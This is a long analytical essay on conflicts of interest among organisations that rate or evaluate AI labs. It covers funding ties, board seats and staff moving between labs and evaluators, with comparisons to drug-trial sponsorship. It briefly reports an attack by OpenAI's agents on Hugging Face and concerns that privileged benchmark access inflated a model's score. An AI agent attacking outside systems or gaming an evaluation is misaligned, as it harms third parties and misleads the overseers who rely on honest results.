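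The frequency of such pressure is hard to estimate because researchers who give way quietly don't become case studies. Rennie cites a survey of about 2,100 life scientists in which almost 20% reported delaying publication by more than six months, and 28% of those said one reason was to slow the spread of undesired results. That is roughly 5% of all respondents, though the survey didn't establish whether the sponsor or the scientist wanted the delay. In a separate sample of research centres run by universities and industry, 35% of agreements let the sponsor delete information before publication.

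### Registration, disclosure and fees

Trial registration requires researchers to list a trial publicly and state its main outcome in advance. This prevents them from picking the best of ten measures after seeing the data, and lets outsiders notice if a trial never produces a paper. The public US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, and leading medical journals began requiring registration in 2005.

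Kaplan and Irvin examined 55 large heart trials funded by the US government in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (2015). Seventeen of the 30 trials from before 2000 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 from 2000 onward. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, so the success rate might have looked much the same as before if researchers had not declared a main outcome in advance.

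Registration may not have caused all of this striking drop. None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication and all of the later ones had, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have contributed. For instance, routine care may have improved, making it harder for new treatments to beat. Many of the later trials also began in the 1990s, before the registry existed, so their researchers registered them partway through. Disappointing results are also common in very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that only 41 of 120 had a significant main result, and 33 of those 41 favoured the treatment.

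The study is also better evidence about researchers' freedom to choose an outcome than about sponsors, since industry co-sponsorship made no difference to the chance of a benefit. Oostrom provides more direct evidence, finding that the sponsor's advantage shrank after 2005 and was smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones. Other rules and habits were changing at the same time, so it is uncertain how much registration itself contributed, but the two studies together make registration the best-supported reform in this field.

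The evidence for payment disclosure is weaker. A US law passed in 2010 requires drug companies to report their payments to doctors, and journals ask authors to declare their ties. According to the Independent, Wang and colleagues found that 23% of authors with conflicts of interest had not disclosed them. Even when a tie is declared, readers may learn little from it. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials of cholesterol drugs. Of these, 95 disclosed industry funding, but only 20 of those explained what the sponsor had done.

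Oostrom cites some evidence that doctors discount trials they know a drug company funded. It is less clear whether this affects what they prescribe, or whether they discount by the right amount. Disclosure also doesn't remove researchers' ties to industry. Every later heart trial that included disclosures had an author who had consulted for industry, yet nearly all of these trials reported that the treatment hadn't worked.

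The FDA takes money from the companies it regulates. Since 1992, drug companies have paid it user fees when they apply for approval, and in return the agency has committed to deadlines for its decisions. The fees now cover most of the cost of reviewing new drugs. Critics argue that an agency that negotiates its income and deadlines with an industry will come to see that industry as its customer. Supporters answer that the fees pay for more reviewers, that patients get useful drugs sooner, and that a company pays whether or not it wins approval.

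Reviews became much faster, but that alone doesn't show that they became more lenient. Researchers and the agency have disagreed about whether drugs approved just before a deadline later caused more safety problems. The arrangement differs from issuer-pays credit ratings because a company that dislikes the FDA's decision can't take its drug to another American regulator. The remaining worry is that the agency depends on the industry as a whole.

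### A grade has no patients to count

Unlike drug trials and credit ratings, safety grades for AI labs don't have outcomes that anyone can count. Researchers can also repeat a drug trial. If a company tests a rival's drug at a bad dose, someone else can test it at a better one, but nobody can rerun a year of an AI lab's history with stricter safety practices.

A safety grade also relies more on judgement than a drug trial does, which probably gives a sponsor more room to influence the result. Studies of whether statins, a type of cholesterol drug, are worth their cost offer one sign of this, because they depend heavily on assumptions about prices and future health. Every company-sponsored study reviewed in *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention* reached a favourable conclusion about the sponsor's drug. As with issuer-pays ratings, the closest parallel in AI is an evaluator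 that a lab pays, not a donor-funded scorecard. A half-hearted test for a dangerous ability could make a model look safer than it is, much as a badly chosen dose can skew a drug trial.

Trial registration would only partly carry over to comparisons of AI labs. An assessor can publish its criteria and closing date before looking at any lab, and the Future of Life Institute already keeps most of its indicators from one edition of its index to the next. But its reviewers choose their own weights after seeing the evidence, which is close to choosing a trial's main outcome after seeing the data. The Stanford transparency index assigns fixed points, so its scorers have less to decide afterwards.

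The three cases of pressure apply to people who assess AI labs better than the statistics do, because the pressure came through contracts, employers and fear of lawyers, none of which is specific to medicine. A call to a former chairman was enough to quiet Buse, who had a secure profession and the backing of a university. An assessor at a small non-profit may have neither. Dong's numbers also still existed when the company relented in 1996, and anyone could check them. If an assessor softens a judgement about a lab, there may be no original result to publish later.

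## Who funds the people who compare AI companies

Outsiders can rarely see an assessor soften a verdict, but they can often find out who funds the assessor, because several organisations in this field publish lists of their funders. The most direct tie between an assessor and a lab is the lab paying for the work. Less directly, a lab might let an assessor use its models for free, or its employees might donate their own money. The most distant tie is a grant from a foundation that owns shares in the lab.

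Documenting one of these ties does not show that it changed a verdict, which needs separate evidence.

### When a lab pays

Anthropic's deal with Accenture is the largest of these arrangements. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for the work. Accenture's evaluators will try to break Anthropic's models, test their safeguards, and assess whether they behave as intended.

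Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. A small non-profit with one big client would be far more dependent on that client. Accenture's other business with Anthropic may matter more. Accenture is the biggest corporate user of Claude Code and also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a finding that Claude was unsafe could worry its customers.

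As Stanciuc reported, Anthropic would prefer pooled or government money if it existed. The company also says it remains responsible for the safety of its models. The partnership is less than three months old, so it is too early to check whether it has changed any verdict.

Faculty, the Accenture business leading the work, has an older link to an Anthropic investor. Fortune (2020) reported that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had given Faculty cryptocurrency to support its work on the risks of current AI systems. Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021. A gift that old gives Faculty little reason to favour Anthropic now.

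Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures AI progress, was criticised for its delay in disclosing that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI said that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch revealed the funding only after OpenAI's announcement, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about it. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, though it had agreed verbally not to train its models on them.

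Critics suspected this access had inflated o3's score. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted the secrecy was a mistake. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the score was genuine but would not vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test.

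The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The gap doesn't establish that OpenAI cheated, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI might also have used more computing power or a different selection of problems. But Epoch embarrassed a client by publishing the result, which is some evidence that the money had not bought a favourable one.

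Epoch AI now names its clients in *Funders*, which lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. This includes model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025 and more FrontierMath work for OpenAI in 2026. Before accepting a client, staff ask whether Epoch will have full editorial independence. The list doesn't give prices, so readers can't tell how much of Epoch's income comes from labs. Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares.

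FAR.AI, another research non-profit, promises in *We are committed to transparency* to disclose the fraction of its revenue that comes from consulting for commercial developers. It keeps the right to publish what it learns from paid work, except for confidential information, and has turned down contracts that restricted its rights. It may delay publishing a finding to prevent a clear safety harm, for example until a developer has fixed a vulnerability, but not to protect a company from competitive damage. These commitments protect readers less if a contract defines "confidential" broadly.

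Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates films, apps and AI products for families, has a looser tie to OpenAI. In January 2024 the two organisations announced a partnership to write AI guidelines for parents, teachers and teenagers, and to choose family-friendly chatbots for OpenAI's online store using Common Sense's ratings. Two years later they merged their rival proposals for a California ballot measure on children and AI. Common Sense says that product makers, funders and partners do not influence its ratings.

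By September 2025, Common Sense, a partner of OpenAI, had rated Anthropic's Claude a minimal risk, ChatGPT a moderate risk, Google's Gemini a high risk and Meta AI an unacceptable risk. ChatGPT's rating might reflect favoritism, although Claude's was better. That November, Common Sense also warned that ChatGPT and its main competitors were unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support. The products differ, so a handful of ratings can't show whether the partnership helped OpenAI.

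### Free model use and employees' donations

METR has not accepted money from AI companies, but it relies on many free tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has listed this free access among the incentives that could conflict with METR's independence. She wrote that several labs provided it for research even when METR was not evaluating their models. If a lab withdrew it, METR would have to buy the tokens or do less research.

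Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, may accept computing credits and promises to disclose them in any research that uses them. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* gives unusually precise figures for its income. In 2025, 6% of its revenue came from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings. It received nothing from the companies, and by November 2026 it had done no paid evaluations, although its policy permits them.

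Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI supplied 38% of Transluce's revenue, with more than five times as much coming from Anthropic's staff as from OpenAI's. If Transluce compared the two companies, it would have more to lose by offending donors at Anthropic, though those donors may well want an honest assessment of their employer. The 38% may understate Transluce's financial ties to the labs, because it counts only people who worked for a lab when they donated and would exclude a former employee who still owned shares.

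Transluce has rules to limit the effect of financial ties on its work. It holds no shares in AI developers, and it does not let anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer evaluate that developer's systems. When it publishes an evaluation, it discloses whether it has taken money from the developer, its immediate competitors or their employees.

METR once had a similar policy on donations. Barnes wrote that it was open to gifts from lab employees, other than senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of its funding. METR has since become stricter and, according to its *Why donate?*, cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This wording may still leave a gap, because METR also takes grants from pooled funds such as those of Longview Philanthropy. A lab employee could give to a pooled fund without directing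 where the money goes, and the fund's managers could then grant it to METR.

METR also receives some government money. The UK's AI Security Institute funds it, and the European AI Office pays it for technical assistance, though that contract is only a small part of METR's income.

The ban on employees' donations could soon cost METR much more. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the flotation price. Many other employees will become millionaires, though they can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the wealth of leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving.

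Charities began planning for this money long before it arrived. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes a discussion among effective altruists that began almost a year before the flotation. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a project at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, reasoned that if his favourite charities were about to receive far more donations, a dollar given now would do more good than one given later. An assessor that hopes for a large gift from Anthropic employees next year likewise has a reason to be tactful in its criticism this year, even though its accounts would show no tie to them.

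### Donors who own shares

Anthropic raised $124 million from its first outside investors in May 2021. Besides Tallinn, they included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. All three also fund AI safety work, and their money has reached several assessors and evaluators.

Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, Schmidt Sciences, supports both METR and Epoch AI. Both have also received money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn's donations initially funded. The fund helps donors choose where to give and expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. One objection is that investors may later find it socially harder to publicly criticise a company they have invested in.

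Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give mainly through their foundation, Good Ventures, on the advice of Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient accounts for $47.8 million, or about 96%, of the donations to Epoch AI for which Epoch discloses an amount. It also provided $55 million in 2019 to start Georgetown's CSET. In a 2023 paper, CSET researchers contrasted OpenAI's and Anthropic's chatbot releases in terms that favoured Anthropic. Their centre's founding donor was an Anthropic investor at the time. There is no evidence that Moskovitz or his advisers influenced the paper.

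Forbes reported in 2025 that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved an Anthropic stake worth about $500 million into a non-profit vehicle. They would not profit personally if the share price rose, but they would have more to donate to the organisations they support.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* mostly covers staff. People who recommend grants must disclose close relationships and financial interests, and may have to withdraw from a decision. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list. The published summary does not cover what Coefficient's main donors own and does not mention Anthropic. Since the flotation, neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures appears to have said publicly how much of its giving depends on Anthropic's shares.

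That dependence will probably grow. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives and predicts that it will be one of the two main channels for the new AI wealth. Coefficient's chief executive told Semafor that "you don't necessarily want [companies] regulating themselves". A funder with that view has reason to support tough assessors. But at the flotation price, a 1% fall in Anthropic's shares would reduce the value of the co-founders' pledge alone by $1.1 billion. Some people in effective altruism already argue, on financial grounds, that the movement's charitable money depends too heavily on one company.

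Readers often can't trace these interests. Bak-Coleman points out that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard lets an evaluator's donors hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them.

Semafor's other main channel, the OpenAI Foundation, is much closer to a lab. In January 2026 it owned 26% of OpenAI and shared all but one of its directors with the company, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Transluce treats the foundation as an AI developer under its own policy. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, defends the link by arguing that the company's success gives the foundation more money for charity.

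When OpenAI offered $2 million in grants for research into the harms of AI, critics called it "grantwashing" and warned that it could create conflicts of interest for researchers. Another grant suggests that recipients can stay critical. PICO California, a network of community organisations, accepted $450,000 from OpenAI's foundation, with no limits on advocacy beyond the usual rules for US charities. It planned to stay in a coalition that campaigns to make the foundation more accountable. However, PICO doesn't rate labs, and a research group that depended on repeated grants might be more cautious.

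Donors' shareholdings also led to a dispute at the United Nations. In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which advises governments, published a brief on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Within days, Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (2026) that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the article, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts".

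The panel's declared funders are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation. Tech Policy Press objected that the panel's first report did not state the amounts, and that naming donors does not by itself manage their influence. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, traces part of the problem to the panel's creation, when governments could not agree on detailed principles and so left open how the panel would get its rules of procedure. At the UN's climate panel, an assembly of member states decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

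Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel's brief treated the attack mainly as a failure of the model and neglected OpenAI's responsibility for overseeing it. That could suit OpenAI. But experts who have long feared losing control of AI might well have chosen that emphasis without encouragement from donors, and a company gains little when a UN panel warns governments that its agents may be uncontrollable.

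### Money from a lab's rivals

According to its *Finances* page, the Future of Life Institute accepts no donations from big technology companies or from anyone seeking to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across most tasks. The page lists Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI as examples.

Some of the institute's early donors had stakes in AI labs or acquired them later. Musk funded its first research grant programme shortly after it was founded in 2014, then co-founded OpenAI and later xAI, both of which the institute now grades. Tallinn, who has also donated, is one of its five directors and an investor in Anthropic. The institute says he follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors and that no other donor influences its positions. xAI failed in the institute's latest index, so there is little sign that Musk's gift won it any favour.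 Anthropic came first, but outside reviewers set the grades and may have thought its practices were better.

The institute's largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. His 2021 gift came without conditions, and he has no role in the institute's decisions. Part of the money serves as an endowment, so the institute could spend $46.2 million in 2025 while doing little fundraising. It could probably lose all its current donors and still publish the next *AI Safety Index*, a security few other assessors have. More than half of the institute's 2025 spending, $26.7 million, went on grants to other charities, so some organisations in the field may be reluctant to criticise it.

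Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators, has a more recent tie to a rival. Anthropic took part in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in 2025. Bak-Coleman argues that the Forum's standard doesn't deal properly with such cases. The standard rules out financial control by the lab under evaluation but doesn't expressly rule out control by a competitor, although it would require Goodfire to disclose any stake that Anthropic still holds.

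Bak-Coleman contrasts this with two American heart associations' rules for writing medical guidelines. Under those rules, a tie to a company counts if the company makes a competing product. A panellist with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. Bak-Coleman criticizes a gap in the standard and does not accuse Goodfire of slanting its work on OpenAI.

### Google and New America

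A 2017 dispute at New America, a Washington think tank, left a clearer record of how a donor's interests can affect an institution. New America had received more than $21 million from Google, Eric Schmidt and Schmidt's family foundation since 1999, and Schmidt had chaired its board. Its Open Markets team argued that Google and other technology companies had become monopolies.

That June, the European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Barry Lynn, who led Open Markets, published a statement praising the decision and urging American regulators to follow it. According to the New York Times, Schmidt told New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, that he was displeased. The statement disappeared from the think tank's website and reappeared a few hours later. A few days after that, Slaughter told Lynn that his team of about ten people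 would have to leave.

Slaughter denied that Google was behind the decision and said that Lynn had repeatedly failed to be open and cooperative with colleagues. Google denied having threatened to withdraw its funding. Both denials may be true, but Google's funding had already become an issue between Slaughter and Lynn. In 2016, as Lynn's team prepared a conference on monopolies, Slaughter emailed him that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google and asked him to consider how he was putting other people's funding at risk.

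Lynn's team continued its work as the independent Open Markets Institute. No comparable email about an AI assessor seems to have become public, but this one did so only after the team and its employer had fallen out.

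## Board seats, jobs and personal ties

A dispute at OpenAI is much better documented than the one at New America because the people involved later had to testify under oath in a lawsuit. The dispute was partly about a policy paper that compared OpenAI with Anthropic and had an OpenAI board member among its three authors.

### The theory behind *Decoding Intentions*

Helen Toner joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in 2021 while working at CSET, the Georgetown research centre. In October 2023, she and two colleagues, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels, published CSET's *Decoding Intentions*. The paper examines how governments can tell whether other governments and companies mean what they say about AI. Anyone can promise to be careful, so a promise alone is weak evidence. *Decoding Intentions* recommends looking for costly signals, which CSET defines as statements or actions that leave the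 sender worse off if they fail to follow through.

A delay is evidence that a lab cares about safety only if it costs the lab more than the lab gains in reputation. Suppose that delaying a chatbot would cost a lab $50 million in sales but improve its reputation by an amount worth $30 million. A lab that cares only about profit would not delay. A lab that also values the extra safety at $40 million would, because its total gain would be $70 million. An observer who sees a lab delay can therefore infer that it cares about safety. If the better reputation were worth $60 million, both labs would delay because it would be profitable, and the observer would learn nothing.

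The paper describes four ways for a signal to be costly:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
- Sunk costs are built in from the start, such as the cost of building a testing facility.
- Installment costs fall due later, such as the cost of letting others keep checking how a company uses its AI chips.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender may recover them. A company that invests in models whose workings are easier to understand might later find that they sell better.

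Two of the paper's three case studies are about governments. The third compares how OpenAI and Anthropic released their language models. OpenAI published a system card alongside GPT-4 in March 2023, describing the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. The authors thought the card largely failed to signal a commitment to safety, because ChatGPT's release four months earlier had overshadowed it and appeared to have set off "frantic corner-cutting" at other companies. Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable product. The authors counted the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost that made its commitment to safety more credible.

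The comparison is weakest on Anthropic's motives. According to the paper, Anthropic wanted to promote good norms in the industry and was not trying to recover its losses through a larger market share. Outsiders can't easily check that. A young company might also delay a product because it is short of computing power, or because it expects a reputation for caution to benefit it later. An author who wanted to praise OpenAI could have written instead about the months it spent testing GPT-4 before releasing it.

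### Altman's objection and the board crisis

The New York Times reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded Toner. He considered the paper dangerous to the company at a time when the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as academic work.

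Altman had a point, since a regulator could quote a director's criticism against the company. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, partly agreed with him. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had found the article strange, and that publishing it as a director was "not far from obviously inappropriate". He had discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave, and at one point supported her leaving. But he also sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that autumn accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, so he was not simply taking Altman's side.

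Toner says that Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, published testimony that supports her. Tasha McCauley, another director, agreed under questioning that Altman had falsely claimed McCauley thought Toner should obviously leave. The New Yorker, citing a person familiar with Altman's thinking, reported that he admitted to having been "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director but denied trying to manipulate the board.

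Toner's seat mattered beyond the paper because the board had only six members. On 17 November 2023, four of them (Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo) removed Altman as chief executive. If an ally of Altman had held Toner's seat, the vote might have been tied three to three.

Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit over Altman's firing. Sutskever withdrew his support for it because he thought it would destroy the company, and Altman was back within five days. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, recounts Toner's claim that a company lawyer tried to intimidate her by saying that the firing might bring the company down and that she would breach her duties as a director if she didn't resign immediately. Toner thought that even the company's collapse might be consistent with its mission of making sure advanced AI benefits humanity. She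 and McCauley left the board when Altman returned.

Many accounts of the crisis give the paper a large role, but Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that the press had "way overplayed" it. She said the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire Altman when he began lobbying against her in late October. McCauley's testimony is consistent with this. She confirmed that six problems had contributed to the decision to fire him. One was Altman's alleged misstatement about Toner. Others included a test of GPT-4 in India without the required safety review and Altman's slowness to agree on a new director with expertise in AI safety.

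OpenAI's later directors took a different view of Altman. They hired a law firm to investigate, and the firm attributed the firing to a loss of trust. Fortune (2024) reported that in March 2024 the directors unanimously concluded that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were the right leaders.

The dispute came up again in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission and went to trial in spring 2026. Altman told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony*. The jury sided with OpenAI, and KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. But the case concerned OpenAI's duties as a charity, so the verdict doesn't establish who told the truth about Toner.

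### What a director owes and what a scholar owes

A scholar who compares two companies owes readers everything relevant they know, but one who sits on a company's board also owes duties to that organisation. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, described those duties to the jury as an expert witness for Musk, at $1,500 an hour. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he said that a non-profit's directors owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission, and that a non-profit has no owners to enrich. By that standard, an OpenAI director who publishes accurate criticism of the company could be serving its mission. But most boards expect directors to raise complaints internally first and to keep what they learn confidential.

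Confidentiality is the more serious problem for readers. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, the Daily Journal reported. That would have been highly relevant to a paper about how carefully two labs released their chatbots, but she did not make it public until after she left the board. Her seat may therefore have made the paper's verdict on OpenAI milder than her own, though Altman thought the paper was too harsh.

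Toner also had links to people close to Anthropic. She had worked at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, whose former head, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about these connections in his deposition. The connections don't show that Toner's praise for Anthropic was insincere, but a reader who knew only about her board seat would have expected her to be biased towards OpenAI.

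The paper's note on its authors disclosed that Toner served unpaid on OpenAI's board. This was useful to readers, but it didn't resolve the conflict or help OpenAI, since Altman's complaint was that her seat gave the criticism extra weight.

If Toner had resigned, she could have written about anything already public, but she would still have had to keep the board's secrets. The board would also have lost an independent vote just as it was considering whether to fire the chief executive. Requiring directors to resign before they criticise a company in print would tend to remove the most critical directors from boards.

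Recusal would probably have worked best. Toner could have left the case study on AI companies to her co-authors, Imbrie and Daniels, and disclosed this in the paper. Readers would have lost little, because Imbrie and Daniels could assess the public evidence and Toner couldn't use the private evidence anyway. Doing this every time would be harder, because a specialist in AI policy who stays out of every comparison involving OpenAI has to avoid much of the subject.

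OpenAI's board had discussed conflicts of interest in some detail, but mainly those involving competitors. In testimony that Heath published, Toner said the directors had agreed that a director should not be closely involved with a company training its own advanced language models. That principle applied to Shivon Zilis, who has children with Musk and had to leave the board in early 2023 when his plans for a rival AI company became known. It gave no guidance on what a director could publish about OpenAI.

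### Four candidates for one board

Before the crisis, OpenAI's board considered four AI safety experts as possible directors: Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra, Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt. None of them joined at the time. Steinhardt later co-founded Transluce, a non-profit evaluator. Cotra now works at METR, and Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit. Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026.

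Christiano and Cotra are married. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* says that she and two others wrote the METR and Redwood Research investigation into the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. As METR has said, Christiano was appointed after that work had ended, so he owed OpenAI no duties as a director during the investigation. However, companies usually discuss a board seat with a candidate well before they announce it, so the date of OpenAI's first approach matters too. Cotra has called the incident a major warning shot, which doesn't suggest that she went easy on the company.

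The marriage matters more for METR's future work. The OpenAI Foundation says that Christiano sits on the committee overseeing safety and security across OpenAI. If Cotra assessed OpenAI's safety practices now, she would partly be judging her husband's work. METR could avoid this by keeping her off such assessments, but they would then lack her detailed knowledge of OpenAI's worst incident. METR would also still have a tie to Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR later split off (Axios, *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, 2026).

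In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

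That is arguably a harsher judgement than anything in *Decoding Intentions*, and Christiano published it on the day he announced that he was joining the board. But he criticised the whole industry, which gives OpenAI's competitors no advantage, whereas Toner's paper said that a particular competitor had behaved better. A director who writes about AI safety can probably say a great deal about the industry without making things as awkward for the company as a ranking would.

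### Moving between labs and evaluators

Evaluators also hire people from the labs. The AI Evaluator Forum's checklist for its members covers whether anyone working on an evaluation also works for the lab or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman objects that this misses people who have just left a lab, have recently consulted for one, or are about to join one.

One of his examples is Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI for METR. METR credits him in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which assessed OpenAI among others, but the report's checklist doesn't mention his recent job at OpenAI. Another is Luke Hewitt, who advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to the system card for GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the model. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months, a rule that would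 have covered Cunningham.

Disclosing a former job tells readers little about how it might bias a researcher. According to Wired, Cunningham left OpenAI after concluding that it had become difficult to publish high-quality research there, and warned colleagues that their team was starting to act as an advocacy arm for the company. "Formerly of OpenAI" could describe someone with friends at the company or someone with a grievance against it. To judge which, readers would need to know why the person left, and few organisations would publish that about their own staff.

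Others have moved from outside evaluators to AI labs. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of the evaluator Apollo Research before joining OpenAI. Jasmine Wang, a former OpenAI intern, led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI. Tomek Korbak, who had once worked at Anthropic, was METR's technical contact at OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation. As a result of these moves, OpenAI had employees who understood what outside evaluators needed and whom the evaluators already knew.

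In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Accounts of the reasons differ, and the three deny being the source of a leak to the press. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that OpenAI had encouraged them to draw on the expertise of independent safety organisations, and that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) took the firings as a sign that labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

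The three former employees have an obvious interest in their version of events, but their case suggests that friendships between evaluators and lab staff can help evaluators as well as protect the lab. A friend inside a company may tell an evaluator which document to ask for. The company can end that help by dismissing the friend, without contacting the evaluator.

METR's recent assessment of Anthropic found that the company was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Alongside the assessment, METR disclosed one evaluator's job talks with Anthropic, but it answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. Both statements were accurate, but someone who read only the checklist would have missed the conflict.

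Readers had to rely on the evaluator's judgement because they could not repeat the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an evaluator who hoped to join Anthropic could have chosen one favourable to the company without misreporting anything, much as credit analysts gave better ratings to companies that later hired them.

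Anthropic's definition of independence rules out equity in the company and dependence on it, but would not have excluded this evaluator. Someone negotiating for a job may hold no shares yet but expect to receive some soon. METR published the assessment two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the prospect of owning some was unusually attractive.

METR could have taken the evaluator off the project as soon as the talks began. A big accounting firm could do that easily, but METR has only about 35 employees, according to Gyges, and few of them may have the right skills and clearance to see a lab's secrets. A rule that removes evaluators from a project whenever a lab approaches them would also let a lab get rid of a troublesome evaluator by offering them a job. Such a rule would work well only if METR could replace people quickly.

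### Ties that could make a critic harsher

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's flotation, the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement calling the lab "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the statement accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its commitment to pause development unilaterally. Within a week, the centre had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

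Hendrycks, who runs the centre, has advised a competitor, xAI, which named him as its safety adviser when Musk launched the company in 2023. It's unclear whether he still holds the role now that xAI is part of SpaceX. Hendrycks has said that he took a salary of one dollar and no shares, so he had little to gain financially. In 2024, critics of a Californian AI bill that his centre supported said he could profit from it through his stake in the AI security company Gray Swan. He then gave up the stake, which was an example of what *Decoding Intentions* calls a costly signal.

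Even an unpaid adviser can feel loyal to a company, though. The statement attacked the lab that came first in the *AI Safety Index*, which xAI failed, and xAI could benefit if the statement drove recruits or investors away from Anthropic. A simpler explanation for the criticism is that Anthropic presents itself as the careful lab, so critics who think it has broken its promises have more to say about it than about companies that promised less. The flotation also guaranteed attention. The centre has received grants from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors were early investors in Anthropic, and those grants might have made it gentler on the company.

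Hendrycks's role at xAI has little bearing on whether the statement was right. Anyone can confirm that Anthropic replaced its binding commitment by comparing the two versions of its safety framework. The signatories also ranged from safety researchers to people who want to speed up AI development. His role might matter to the choice of target, because nobody outside the centre can tell whether it would have organised a similar statement about xAI.

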